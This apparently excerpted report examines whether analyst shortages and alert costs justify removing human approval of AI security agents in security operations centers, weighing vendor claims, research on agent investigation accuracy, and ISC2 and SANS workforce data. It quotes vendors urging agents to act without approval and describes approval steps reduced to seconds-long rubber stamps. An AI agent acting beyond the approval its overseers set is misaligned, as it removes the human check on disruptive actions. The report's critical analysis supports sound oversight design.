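# Analyst shortages and alert costs as reasons to remove human approval of AI security agents

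## What security analysts approve, and the argument for stopping

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Some organizations staff their own SOC, and others pay an outside company to do the work. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the US research nonprofit MITRE, describes both models. Much of the work of a SOC's staff, called analysts, is dealing with alerts, which are notices from security tools that something may be wrong. Most alerts turn out to be harmless.

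Security companies now sell AI agents, built on large language models, that take over part of the analysts' work. Depending on the product and its settings, an agent either waits for a person's approval before it acts or acts without it. A common argument for removing approval is that trained analysts are too few, and each alert too expensive, for a person to review everything. A separate argument is that attackers move too fast to wait for approval. CrowdStrike (2026) gives an average of 29 minutes between a criminal's first foothold and the spread to other machines. The argument from speed would hold even if analysts were plentiful.

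### One alert, from detection to containment

A worked example in *Triage and respond to cases*, Google's guide to its SOC software, starts with an alert named "Suspicious PowerShell Execution". PowerShell is a command tool built into Windows that both administrators and attackers use every day.

Computers, network devices and cloud accounts send their logs to a central system, usually called a SIEM (security information and event management), which raises an alert when a record matches a detection rule. Software has to do this first pass because there are too many events for people to read. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US government's guidance on the subject, advises organizations to rely on technical filters to reduce the events to a subset people can read.

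The next step is investigation, which means gathering evidence to decide whether the alert reflects a real attack. The alert alone is seldom enough to tell. Many alerts are what Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, call benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity was legitimate in that organization. Only a check of the local context can show this. For the PowerShell alert, an analyst would want to know which program launched the command, whose account ran it, and whether the computer then contacted an unfamiliar address. In a typical SOC, Tier 1 analysts do the initial screening, Tier 2 analysts take the cases that need deeper work, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for attacks that raised no alert.

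The investigation ends with a verdict of malicious or harmless. A Tier 1 analyst closes the alert if they think it is harmless and otherwise escalates it to Tier 2. An unnecessary escalation wastes a colleague's time, but a wrongly closed alert may get no further review, which lets a real attack continue unnoticed.

If the verdict is malicious, the SOC takes a containment action to limit the attack. In Google's example, the action is "Isolate Host", which cuts the computer off from the network. If the verdict was wrong, somebody needlessly loses the use of a working laptop, or a company loses the use of its payroll server. NIST suggests that organizations consider automating some containment, such as quarantining malware, and recommends that staff keep the ability to choose and carry out containment by hand.

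### What agents do at each stage

Agents now work at each of these stages. Google has agents that help create detection rules, investigate alerts and automate responses, and another, still in preview, that searches old logs for attacks the rules missed, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a small research system that investigates alerts automatically. A language model reads the alert and an overview of the surrounding logs. It then selects up to four ready-made database queries, may write one more, and chooses keywords for a text search. Ordinary code runs the searches, under limits that prevent the model from altering data. The model summarizes the results and, in a separate step, uses the summary to classify the alert as malicious,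 benign or uncertain, or to start one more round of evidence gathering. In one example, the searches found 286 failed logins against a single account, and the system classified the alert as malicious and recommended an immediate password reset.

Eilertsen and colleagues ran four small models, all well behind today's best, 100 times each on logs from one recorded attack. The models identified the attack in about 93% of runs with the evidence-gathering searches and in none without them. On harmless logs, only 2 of 400 runs ended in a false verdict of malicious, but one of the models, GPT-5-mini, answered "uncertain" every time. That much caution is safe, but it saves analysts no time on harmless alerts, which make up most of the load. The final verdict is also based on a summary rather than the logs, so an analyst who checks it by reading the same summary will also miss anything the summary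 left out.

Commercial agents already close cases at the verdict stage. Microsoft sells a triage agent that starts automatically when a supported alert appears. It resolves alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it finds a real threat. Closing cases without human review because an agent judges them harmless is called auto-closure.

Containment is the stage where products differ most. In Google's software, the agent's verdict can trigger an automated sequence called a playbook, which might isolate a computer if the verdict is malicious and flag it for review if the verdict is suspicious. Google's *Agentic Automation* adds that a confidence score can also drive later steps. The customer can insert an approval step, where the software must wait for a person's consent. This is why the PowerShell example ends with an isolation that is "pending approval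 or completed." TechInformed noted that Google had not given detailed criteria for when containment needs human approval. In July 2026, the security company Blackpoint Cyber went further with a generally available agent that contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts on its own, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026).

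### Three jobs under one name

"Human review" can mean investigating the alert, confirming the agent's verdict before the case closes, or approving a containment action. An organization can keep or drop each of these jobs separately, but people arguing about human review often treat them as one.

An agent that investigates alerts reads logs and changes nothing on the network, so the danger lies in how its conclusions are used. If nobody checks the alerts it judges harmless, a mistake means a missed attack, with nothing to draw attention to it. Mistakes in containment that nobody approved cause unnecessary disruption, but they are usually noticed and corrected sooner because the person who can no longer log in will call someone.

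Microsoft's handling of suspicious emails shows how different these jobs can be. Microsoft reports that in most organizations, more than 90% of the emails employees flag are false positives, which the agent resolves without an analyst sorting through them. For malicious emails, the agent proposes remediation actions "for SOC analysts to review and approve." A person therefore approves the response to every email the agent judges malicious, but need not see a malicious email that the agent wrongly closes as a false positive, so the approval step cannot correct that mistake.

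"Does a human review the agent?" is therefore a poor question to ask a SOC. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes granting agents authority for one kind of action at a time and recording each grant in a table, with its level of autonomy, the person accountable for it and its expiry date.

### In, on and out of the loop

Supervision is in-the-loop when the agent cannot act until a person approves the action. It is on-the-loop when the agent acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. The agent operates out-of-the-loop when no one sees the action in time to intervene. These terms describe single actions, so all three can apply within one SOC at the same time.

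Requiring human approval does not guarantee careful thought. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a research prototype that cannot change anything on the network until a human operator clicks to approve. The paper reports a median of 6.3 seconds from detection to approval, which leaves the operator almost no time to read the evidence.

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) divides SOC autonomy into five levels, modeled on the scale for self-driving cars. Its labels differ from the definitions above and are used inconsistently. The heading for Level 3 is "Human-in-the-Loop", but the description has analysts supervising "on-the-loop".

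| Level | What happens | Label in the framework | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts read logs and block attackers by hand | Manual operations | None, as there is no agent to supervise |
| 1 | AI scores alerts and suggests actions; analysts decide | Human-in-control | In-the-loop |
| 2 | AI starts routine responses but waits for approval of critical ones | Human-on-the-loop | In-the-loop for critical actions, on-the-loop for the rest |
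| 3 | Agents delete phishing emails, block addresses and isolate computers; analysts step in for exceptions | Both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop | On-the-loop, if someone watches in time to intervene |
| 4 | Agents handle whole incidents; analysts audit periodically | Human-out-of-the-loop | Out-of-the-loop |

In Mohsin and colleagues' example of Level 2, the software isolates an ordinary computer as soon as it detects malware but asks before it isolates a critical server or a privileged account. They also describe AI dismissing false positives from Level 2 upward. An organization at Level 2 may therefore accurately say that humans approve its critical actions and still use auto-closure.

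The framework also calculates how much autonomy a task should get: A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T). Here C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the trust that the AI has earned, each between 0 and 1, and the two λ terms are weights. If complexity is 0.4, risk is 0.6 and both weights are 0.5, a trust of 0.2 gives an autonomy of 0.6, the top of the Level 2 range, and a trust of 0.8 gives 0.9, which is Level 4. At full trust, autonomy is total no matter how risky the task is, which seems a defect. Trust depends on how well the AI explains itself, its record and its uncertainty, but the formula doesn't include the number of analysts available. Mohsin and colleagues mention understaffing as a reason to adopt AI, but under their formula a SOC that loses half its staff has no more reason to trust its agent.

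### The argument from scarcity

The argument for removing approval steps gives that missing reason. Vendors word it differently, but it has four premises and a conclusion, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Alerts exceed the time that analysts have. Counts of alerts and measurements of the time each one takes bear on this.
2. Organizations cannot hire more analysts, or cannot afford them. Workforce surveys bear on hiring, and cost arithmetic on affordability.
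3. Reviewing what agents do uses the same scarce time. Measurements of review time are the relevant evidence, taken separately for verdicts and for containment actions.
4. Removing the review costs little safety. Only controlled experiments, on agents and on the analysts who check them, can test this properly.
5. So approval steps should go. Surveys of practice and product records show whether organizations act on this conclusion, and economic theory may explain why. Neither can show that it is right.

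Security teams do receive more alerts than their analysts can handle, but the size of that gap depends partly on how organizations set their detection rules. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, traces alert fatigue to the tension between rules set broadly enough to miss little and a fixed supply of analysts. An organization can narrow its rules to get fewer alerts, but it will then miss more attacks before any person or machine has reviewed them. NIST recommends tuning rules to bring both false positives and false negatives to an acceptable level.

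How much time human review takes depends heavily on what is being reviewed. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, 10,000 alerts a day would include one linked to an attack. Analysts would need to make thousands of checks to confirm every harmless verdict, but only a handful to approve containment, covering the real attack and whatever the agent wrongly calls malicious. The analyst shortage is therefore a much stronger reason to let agents close alerts automatically than to let them isolate computers without approval, even though the argument's conclusion covers both.

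The argument depends most on its claim about safety, which the other premises support least. Tsegai and colleagues tested this claim for agents working alone. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including an attack, and gave five common agent designs 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. The best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%, often because the agent took an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the simpler designs.

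So the premise can be badly false for one agent and nearly true for another that does the same job. Even the good result needs some caution, because the improved system grew out of the failures on these same alerts, and all but five of the attack alerts came from noisy website scanning, which leaves plenty of traces. Two of the other five came from an intruder gaining higher privileges on a machine, which is closer to what a SOC most fears missing.

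A shortage of analysts is a reason to ration human review, but not necessarily to eliminate it. A SOC could check a random sample of closed cases, or require approval only for critical servers, as in the Level 2 example. The best counterargument is that many alerts would never have been reviewed anyway. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. If nobody was going to open an alert, an agent that reads and closes it removes no human review and may catch something. This is a good defense of automatically closing alerts that analysts would otherwise ignore. It is a much weaker defense of containment without approval, because the agent could take someone's computer off the network in response to an alert that would otherwise have had no effect.

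## What vendors and industry bodies claim

Throughout 2025 and 2026, sellers of security software used press releases, conference talks and trade articles to make versions of the argument that analyst shortages and alert costs justify removing human approval of AI security agents. These sources show what sellers want buyers to believe, but they cannot settle whether it is true, because most of the speakers have something to sell and hardly any measured anything.

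Vendors and industry bodies also want different things. Some say only that agents free analysts for better work. Others want people to approve only exceptions, or to supervise agents without approving their actions. Those who go furthest describe approval itself as the obstacle.

### Statements from mild to strong

CrowdStrike sells computer security software and a family of security agents called Charlotte. In November 2025, it said its new agents were "liberating analysts to focus on the strategic decisions that strengthen security." CrowdStrike was promising analysts better work, and did not address there who should approve the agents' actions.

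Two weeks later, Palo Alto Networks (2025), which sells firewalls and SOC software, predicted that agents would be the "force multiplier" that solves a 4.8 million-person skills gap and ends alert fatigue. It also warned that attackers would try to hijack agents with privileged access, and it called for "autonomy with control." By control it meant software that polices agents as they run, which the company also sells, and it did not say whether a person would approve any of the agents' actions.

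Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the South African software company Dariel, wants people to approve only decisions with serious consequences. In an interview with Gibson (2026), *Security teams can give AI more room to act*, Slankamenac cited the difficulty of finding and keeping experienced staff and proposed automating "according to consequence." An agent could gather evidence or isolate a single laptop with little or no approval. A person would have to approve actions that are harder to reverse, have wider effects or change access rights, and some actions would be off-limits to the agent. Leaders would have to accept that perhaps one or two percent of the automatic actions will be mistakes that somebody reverses by hand. Slankamenac does not expect teams to shrink, because without experienced people "nobody can really review what it's doing."

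Proficio runs SOCs for other companies. Its 2026 marketing page, *Agentic AI SOC*, describes a system that investigates and acts "often without waiting for human approval" and escalates only cases that need human judgment. The agent's design determines which cases count as exceptions, whereas Slankamenac would have the customer's leadership decide.

In CrowdStrike's *The Dawn of the Agentic SOC* (September 2025), chief executive George Kurtz predicted that each analyst would go from working on one threat to managing many agents, much as a remote operator oversees a fleet of driverless cars. People would be "moving up, not out." The comparison leaves little room for human approval of each action, since nobody could run a fleet while approving every turn. Kurtz was describing the future, and put most security operations of the time at level one or two on a scale of autonomy. Forrester, a research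 firm that advises technology buyers, judged in *CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2025* (2025) that CrowdStrike's agents were not autonomous and would not come close for years.

In *Why Agentic AI is the Essential Reality Check*, an undated post for companies that run phone and internet networks, Cisco adviser Gaurav Gupta calls the analyst in an in-the-loop SOC "a manual bottleneck approving every tactical step." Cisco owns the SOC software company Splunk. Gupta wants agents to act on their own within limits that analysts set, and to call in a person when they meet an anomaly or aren't confident enough to make a decision.

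Emma Smith, who is responsible for Vodafone's own security and has no security product to promote, expressed a similar view in March 2026 at RSAC, a large security conference in San Francisco. *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) reports that Smith said people cannot be "the controller or the reviewer of everything" because that will not scale, and that they risk getting stuck with the boring job of checking off AI actions. Smith added that the controls Vodafone relies on least are the ones that depend on human behavior. This argument doesn't depend on a shortage of analysts, since it would also apply to a fully staffed team. It is a stronger argument for relying on a firewall rule, which gives the same answer every time, than on a language model, which may not.

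Curt Aubley, chief executive of Sevii, uses the strongest language. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) wrote in July that it was "time to take AI off the leash." Aubley presents security as a war of attrition over staff and budget, and human oversight of defensive AI as close to bureaucracy, but would still keep people for high-risk decisions. *Meet the World’s First Level 5 Autonomous Defense & Remediation Platform*, a page by the reseller Carahsoft, offers Sevii's agents with "humans in the loop optional." Carahsoft's *Sevii Solutions for Every Organization* describes a setting that lets customers choose which actions need a person's sign-off.

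The heads of the biggest vendors have lately argued more from speed than from staffing. By September 2026, according to CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026), Kurtz was telling customers that attacks now leave defenders "no time at all." In a November 2025 speech covered in CRN's *SentinelOne CEO Tomer Weingarten’s 5 Boldest Statements At OneCon 2025* (2025), Weingarten, who runs CrowdStrike's competitor SentinelOne, called for security to move into "an autonomous mode." He cited the severity of attacks, and also said that security must be auditable and steerable. On Smith's panel, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, rejected human approval for many defensive processes as "too slow."

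### From investigating alerts to approving actions

Many of these texts start from the claim that nobody can investigate every alert and conclude that nobody can approve every action. The first claim is well supported, but the second needs separate evidence because containment actions are much rarer than alerts.

Proficio is the clearest example of a vendor using analyst shortages and alert volume to argue against human approval. It cites 4.8 million "unfilled positions," although that figure estimates how many more staff organizations need and does not count vacancies. It also says that an average large company's SOC gets more than 10,000 alerts a day and that up to 40% go uninvestigated. Those figures would leave 4,000 alerts a day uninvestigated, which is a good reason to have an agent investigate them. Proficio then argues for a SOC that acts without waiting for approval. It does not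 say how many containment actions there are or how long an analyst takes to approve one, so a buyer cannot tell whether approval takes much of anyone's time.

Proficio's false-positive rates don't show how many alerts need a response. Proficio puts the rates above 50% in many SOCs and at 80% in some, which leaves roughly 2,000 to 5,000 alerts a day that are not false. Approval would be a heavy job if each of those needed a response. But no ordinary company faces thousands of separate attacks a day, so most of these alerts must be correct detections of harmless activity, or many alerts about one incident.

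A better argument linking staffing to containment is that someone has to be awake to approve it. A company with four analysts cannot cover every night, and Proficio says that more than 70% of attacks happen outside business hours. Even if the company approves only one isolation a month, that request may arrive at 3 a.m. and wait until morning. AFCEA, an association for people who work in military and government technology, criticizes "human-speed bureaucracy" in its magazine and describes a 20-minute wait for approval before a SOC isolates a server. Most of those 20 minutes probably pass before anyone looks at the request, and a longer queue or a smaller shift makes the wait longer. A shortage can therefore be a good reason to let an agent isolate a laptop overnight, especially as someone can reconnect it in the morning. It is a weaker reason to drop approval altogether, because another person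 could be on call. Proficio also has staffed centers in several time zones that could give the approval.

Gupta moves between the two claims within a few paragraphs. Gupta lists scattered tools, too many alerts and missing data as problems, and gives the example of an outage in which alerts arrive from ten systems that don't share information. These problems all slow analysts down while they gather evidence. An agent could take over that work without removing any approval step, but Gupta names approval as the bottleneck. Gupta also proposes that the agent call for help when its confidence is low, which depends on the agent recognizing when it might be wrong. The agents in Tsegai and colleagues' test often took an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong, and an agent that does this has no reason to ask for help.

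Some arguments against human approval are based on the number of agents across a whole business, rather than in the SOC. An opinion article from SC Media calls approval an "arithmetic problem" because agents will multiply much faster than the people who supervise them. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), part of its August coverage of the security conference Black Hat, starts from a similar expectation, that companies will soon deploy thousands of agents. Anna Collard of KnowBe4, which sells security training, shares this expectation and told IT-Online that a person cannot effectively supervise an agent working at machine speed. Across a business, each new agent brings new actions for someone to approve. In a SOC, the number of containment actions depends on how many attacks there are and how many false alarms the agents raise. Ten times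 as many investigating agents would not produce ten times as many computers to isolate, unless they raised far more false alarms.

Other vendors make the staffing argument but claim only what the evidence supports. According to SiliconANGLE's *Finding big money for AI and a smaller world for security* (2026), the start-up Dropzone AI, which sells an agent that investigates alerts, said at Black Hat that people could not launch a thousand investigations at once. This claim is clearly true and applies only to investigation.

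ManageEngine (2026), which sells IT management software, is as pessimistic about hiring as Proficio, calling it "impossible" to hire a way out of the shortage. It would let agents triage, investigate and recommend on their own, but would require human authorization before they isolate a server or block a user. Its main example is the toll-road company Transurban, where analysts were triaging only 8% of tickets. Transurban's head of cyber defense, Muhammad Ali Paracha, and his team built one agent to check that tickets were in the right category and another to check the notes before a case closed. Both agents pass their findings to an analyst, who makes the final decision. Transurban's next phase is to automate the whole triage and response process, so analysts may not keep that role.

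### Vendors that sell human approval

Elastic, which sells search and SIEM software, opens its pitch with much the same staffing problems as its competitors. According to its *What is an agentic security operations platform?*, 85% of analysts find their work painful and the average analyst burns out and leaves within two years. Elastic proposes that agents investigate alerts and prepare responses for a person to approve, and it promises that "every action is approved before it executes." Further down the same page, it promises approval only of "every significant response." The second version could let agents carry out some responses without approval, so the customer needs to know who decides what is significant.

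Elastic calls this arrangement "on the loop," though by the usual definition it is in-the-loop supervision. Gupta uses the same phrase for agents that act without consent, so buyers will find one label on opposite designs. Elastic's analysts also review finished cases instead of raw alerts, so they may never see an alert that the agent wrongly dismisses. Microsoft's email agent leaves the same gap.

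Other companies market their human analysts more directly. Huntress' *Human-Led AI in the SOC* advertises analysts who take the hardest and most novel cases across more than five million computers and other devices, while AI handles the well-understood ones. "Human-led" therefore covers a good deal of work that agents do. In *AI in the SOC*, Petrillo (2026), a product executive at the managed-security company BlueVoyant, calls complete autonomy "the wrong goal" and wants people to stay accountable for decisions.

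UnderDefense (2026), which sells outsourced monitoring, warns that a mistaken response, such as locking out an innocent user or taking a production system offline, leaves the customer with two incidents to handle. It argues that a 1% error rate does a lot of damage over thousands or millions of actions. Slankamenac accepts about the same error rate, but the two differ over what the agent is allowed to touch and how often it acts. If an agent isolates 200 laptops a year and is wrong 2% of the time, four people lose a working computer for a while. The same error rate would be intolerable for production servers or thousands of accounts.

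The Information Security Forum, an industry body, recommends human-in-the-loop supervision as the default for any AI that can act on an organization's systems in *Why We Can't Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*. It accepts that automated containment can help in the first seconds of an attack, provided that the process is auditable and passes to a human operator when confidence falls.

According to IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), David Boda of the British lender Nationwide Building Society said at RSAC that he would not let an agent lead his defenses today but saw it as his job to make that possible later. Erez Yalon of Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, responded to the argument that analyst shortages justify autonomy. He hears from many organizations whose security is not mature enough to support a larger team, and he thinks they are not ready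 to hand control to AI either. The companies with the strongest staffing reason to remove approval may be the least able to notice when an agent goes wrong. Slankamenac's remark that only experienced people can review an agent supports this concern.

Opinions differed even at the same event and on the same day. At Black Hat in August 2026, experts cited by TechTarget wanted to move beyond in-the-loop supervision, while security leaders cited in IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) called for human oversight, narrow permissions and audit trails for agents. On 30 November, the day Slankamenac's interview appeared, Sarginson (2026) argued the opposite in TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*. Forrester's *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the people who will "trust, supervise, approve, and fall victim to these systems" barely featured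 in the conference's program.

A few speakers propose a test for when to remove human approval. Randall Degges of Snyk, another seller of code-security tools, told IT Brew that a company should log an agent's decisions, have a person say whether they would have made the same ones, and remove the person as agreement nears 100%. But high agreement is easy to reach when almost every alert is harmless. If one alert in 10,000 belongs to an attack, as in the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, an agent that closes every alert would agree with a perfect analyst 99.99% of the time and catch no attacks. A SOC would do better to measure recall, the share of real attacks that the agent catches, which requires real or staged attacks.

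Sean Duca, whose company getsoteria.ai sells what he calls governed autonomy, also uses an agreement threshold, set at 85%. But in an August 2026 interview with the podcast KBKast (2026), he treated confidence and permission as separate requirements, so an agent can be sure of its verdict and still lack the authority to act on it. The permission requirement addresses cases where the agent is certain but wrong about a server the business depends on, which a confidence score cannot do.

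### Why both messages sell

Buyers who worry about analyst shortages and alerts often also worry about full autonomy. In *The case for keeping humans at the helm* (2026), an opinion piece in CIO, a security leader admits that the promise of a SOC that runs itself "lands hard" with short-staffed teams overwhelmed by alerts, but also says that security leaders distrust the words "fully autonomous."

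Autonomy is attractive because a finance director can easily see its savings. Proficio compares the multimillion-dollar yearly cost of a well-developed in-house SOC with a service fee, but nobody can give a comparable figure for the attacks an unsupervised agent will miss. Proficio also has a financial interest in autonomy, because a company that charges a fee for monitoring keeps more of it when its own analysts handle fewer alerts.

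Human approval is attractive because someone has to answer for mistakes. Palo Alto Networks predicted that 2026 would bring the first major lawsuits to hold executives personally liable for the actions of rogue AI. Kurtz told customers that machines have no accountability and won't be sitting in front of a board to explain their decisions. For an executive who has to face the board, an approval step is a record that a person made the decision, even if that person had only a few seconds to look.

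Large vendors can appeal both to worries about analyst shortages and to worries about agents' mistakes. In 2026, Splunk's customers could read that analysts were a bottleneck, while SiliconANGLE's *Cisco’s warning on agentic AI* reported a warning from Cisco, Splunk's owner, that one wrong action by an agent could do irreversible damage to a business. Cisco also offers software to control agents, so the warning is a sales message too. Vendors' claims can also vary with the audience. CRN's *Palo Alto Networks CEO* reports that in February 2026 the chief executive, Nikesh Arora, responded to investors' fears that AI would replace security products by saying that language models were not accurate enough to take over security operations. Three months earlier, the company had told customers that agents would solve the skills gap. Both statements can be true if Palo Alto Networks' own data makes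 up for what the models lack.

The products make this easy because approval is usually a setting. Andesite, which sells an AI SOC, promises on one page that "critical decisions stay with humans" and that customers will get more security with the same headcount. It can keep both promises if few decisions count as critical. Customers often have to decide which ones do, and many have not. HostingAdvice's *Cyware Survey* reports that the security company Cyware asked just over 100 professionals at RSAC 2026 about AI tools. It found that 77% wanted tools that keep human oversight, but only 32% had clear rules for using them.

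## What workforce surveys show about the shortage

The 4.8 million figure in Proficio's and Palo Alto Networks' marketing is an estimate by ISC2, a nonprofit membership organization for security professionals. Whether it supports removing human approval depends on what ISC2 counted and why security teams are short of staff.

### How ISC2 arrived at 4.8 million

*Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (ISC2, 2024) estimates how many people work in cybersecurity and how many additional workers employers need. ISC2 made these estimates using an online survey of 15,852 security practitioners and managers, conducted in April and May 2024.

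ISC2 estimated the total security workforce at about 5.5 million people, almost unchanged from 2023. It estimated the US workforce first, combining respondents' reports of how many security staff their organizations employ with government counts of businesses of each size, then using outside estimates and the trend from earlier years. Its estimates for other countries are based partly on the US result, because most countries have no reliable outside figures.

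ISC2 calculated the workforce gap with this formula:

Workforce gap = (staff wanted over the next 12 months − current workforce) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

ISC2 estimated the global shortage of security staff in 2024 at 4,763,963 people, 19% more than the year before. It calculates the shortage by subtracting the current workforce, and the net number of people who will join the field over the year, from the number of staff employers want. For example, if a country's employers want 100 staff and have 60, and ten people will enter the field while four leave, the shortage is 34.

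Adding the gap to the workforce gives a total need of about 10.2 million, the figure in Security Management's *Mind the Gaps*. The two numbers cover different sets of countries, because ISC2 included China and India in the gap but left them out of the workforce for lack of reliable data. They therefore don't show that almost half of the security staff the world needs are missing.

The formula also depends on how many staff organizations would like to have, whether or not they could pay for them. For this reason, ISC2 says that hiring freezes and layoffs do not affect the gap. By its own formula, though, layoffs can make the gap larger. If the employers in the example lay off ten of their 60 staff and still want 100, the gap rises from 34 to 44. Hiring is no harder, and probably easier, since ten experienced people are now looking for work. This may be part of the reason the gap grew so much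 in 2024, when 25% of respondents reported layoffs in their security departments and 37% reported budget cuts.

The gap does not count vacancies, and it covers auditors, architects and managers as well as the people who watch for attacks. Only 4% of the respondents were security analysts, and another 4% said they focused on network monitoring and intrusion detection. About a third spent less than half of their working week on security. The gap therefore does not show how many SOC analysts are missing, and the argument for removing human approval because of a shortage depends on that number.

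### Why ISC2 dropped the number

ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), published in December, had a record 16,029 respondents but did not include an estimate of the workforce gap. ISC2 explained that respondents in both 2024 and 2025 had ranked the need for critical skills above the need for more people. In a separate article, ISC2 (2025) described its earlier gap estimates as measuring the "perceived number of additional people needed" and argued that adding people without the right skills would not necessarily help. ISC2 did not withdraw its 2024 estimate, and it noted that respondents still report staff shortages.

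The share of respondents who reported critical or significant skills needs rose from 44% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Staffing improved slightly, with about 34% saying their organization had the right number of security staff, up from 30%, and 4% saying it had too many.

Many of the shortages were due to a lack of money. A third of respondents said their organizations lacked the budget to staff their teams adequately, and 29% said they could not afford people with the skills they needed. When ISC2 asked what caused the skills shortages, 30% said their organizations could not find people with the right skills, and 29% said they lacked the budget to hire enough people. Another 10% said their organizations could find the right people but could not afford them. In 2024, a lack of budget had already overtaken a lack of talent as the most common explanation for staff shortages.

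Employers were also cutting back. Over the previous year, 36% of respondents had seen security budget cuts, 39% hiring freezes and 24% layoffs. Freezes and layoffs were most common at organizations with 10,000 or more employees, where 49% of respondents reported freezes and 32% layoffs, compared with 28% and 17% at the smallest. Large organizations are also the most likely to run their own SOC. If one of them reports that it cannot find enough analysts, its board might first check whether it has frozen hiring.

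No 2026 edition of the study seems to have come out by early December 2026. Proficio's 2026 page relies on a survey from the spring of 2024 and on a measure that ISC2 has since stopped publishing. In October 2026, ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, announced a coalition of employers and standards bodies to study how AI is changing security jobs. He considers it an open question how AI will affect demand for security staff, according to *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026).

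### What SOC staff and their managers report

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, runs a yearly survey of people who work in SOCs. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) analyzed answers from 444 practitioners, including 86 SOC analysts and 67 SOC managers or directors. SANS separately surveyed 69 senior security executives.

Practitioners named a lack of skilled staff as their biggest challenge more often than anything else, but only 14% chose it. Among executives, the most common answer, from 24% (about 17 people), was a lack of visibility across the whole organization, meaning that the SOC cannot see everything happening on its systems. A lack of automation and a lack of skilled staff were their next most common answers.

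Crowley argues that both groups are describing the same problem. The SOC doesn't have enough staff to connect every system to its monitoring tools, so executives cannot see what they are missing or make a case for more staff. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it. Some of the other obstacles practitioners described, such as tools that don't work together and alerts that nobody has linked, need engineering work more than extra reviewers.

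Executives in the survey said staffing most limits their ability to fund security priorities, citing limits on headcount, hiring freezes and competition for experienced people. Employers decide the first two themselves, and only the third comes from the labor market. Crowley adds that technology budgets move faster than headcount approvals. A SOC manager with too many alerts may therefore get an agent approved within weeks but wait much longer for permission to hire an analyst. The SOC then has nobody new to review the agent's work, even if no one decided that review was unnecessary.

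Nearly flat security budgets make this more likely. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) reports that AI has become the leading driver of new security spending. When a budget barely grows, money for agents usually has to come from other spending, and salaries are one of the larger possible sources.

In the SANS survey, 75% of executives said their management understands that technology only works when skilled people run it. Executives were also more likely than practitioners to say that management pays close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff (59% versus 32%).

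### Hiring and layoffs

Postings for security jobs in the United States have fallen, which is not what one would expect if employers were trying to hire analysts and failing. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counts 235,786 postings in the first nine months of the year, down 26.4% from the same months of 2025 and the lowest in the four years that CyberSN, a security staffing company, has tracked.

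The size of that fall is misleading. Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, notes that 2025 was an unusually strong year and that postings are only about 4% below their 2024 level. Postings also count advertised jobs rather than hires.

Job postings in CyberSN's largest category, "defense", fell from about 129,000 in 2023 to about 98,000 in 2026, or 24%. The category includes the analysts and engineers who run and monitor security controls. These counts are estimates based on the category's share of all postings, which fell from 47.1% to 41.5% while total postings also fell. Postings for security analysts fell 11.3% between the second and third quarters of 2026 alone.

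The fall in postings has more than one possible reason. CyberSN's chief executive, Deidre Diamond, told Zorz that turnover among senior executives is delaying the hiring of security leaders. Tighter budgets or agents taking over analysts' work could also explain the fall in analyst postings. If agents are the reason, the absence of analysts is partly a result of automation, so a company can't use it as an independent reason to automate more.

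Few organizations attribute job cuts to AI. SANS Institute's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) reports on a separate survey of 947 people, most of them security leaders. Asked for the main effects of AI on their teams, about half chose less manual analysis, and roughly one in six chose a smaller headcount. Respondents could choose only three effects, so some cuts may be missing. The report's text describes SOC and security analysts as leading "reductions" at 32%, but that figure comes from a chart of roles in which AI is changing the mix of tasks, which doesn't mean the jobs were cut.

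Employers mostly want experienced people. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) covers a study of job advertisements in the G7 countries, in which senior-titled roles grew by 65% and junior roles by 5.9%. In CyberSN's data, only 7.3% of US defense postings were for entry-level jobs. The growth in the G7 study is hard to reconcile with CyberSN's falling totals, although the two studies cover different countries.

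### People, skills or money

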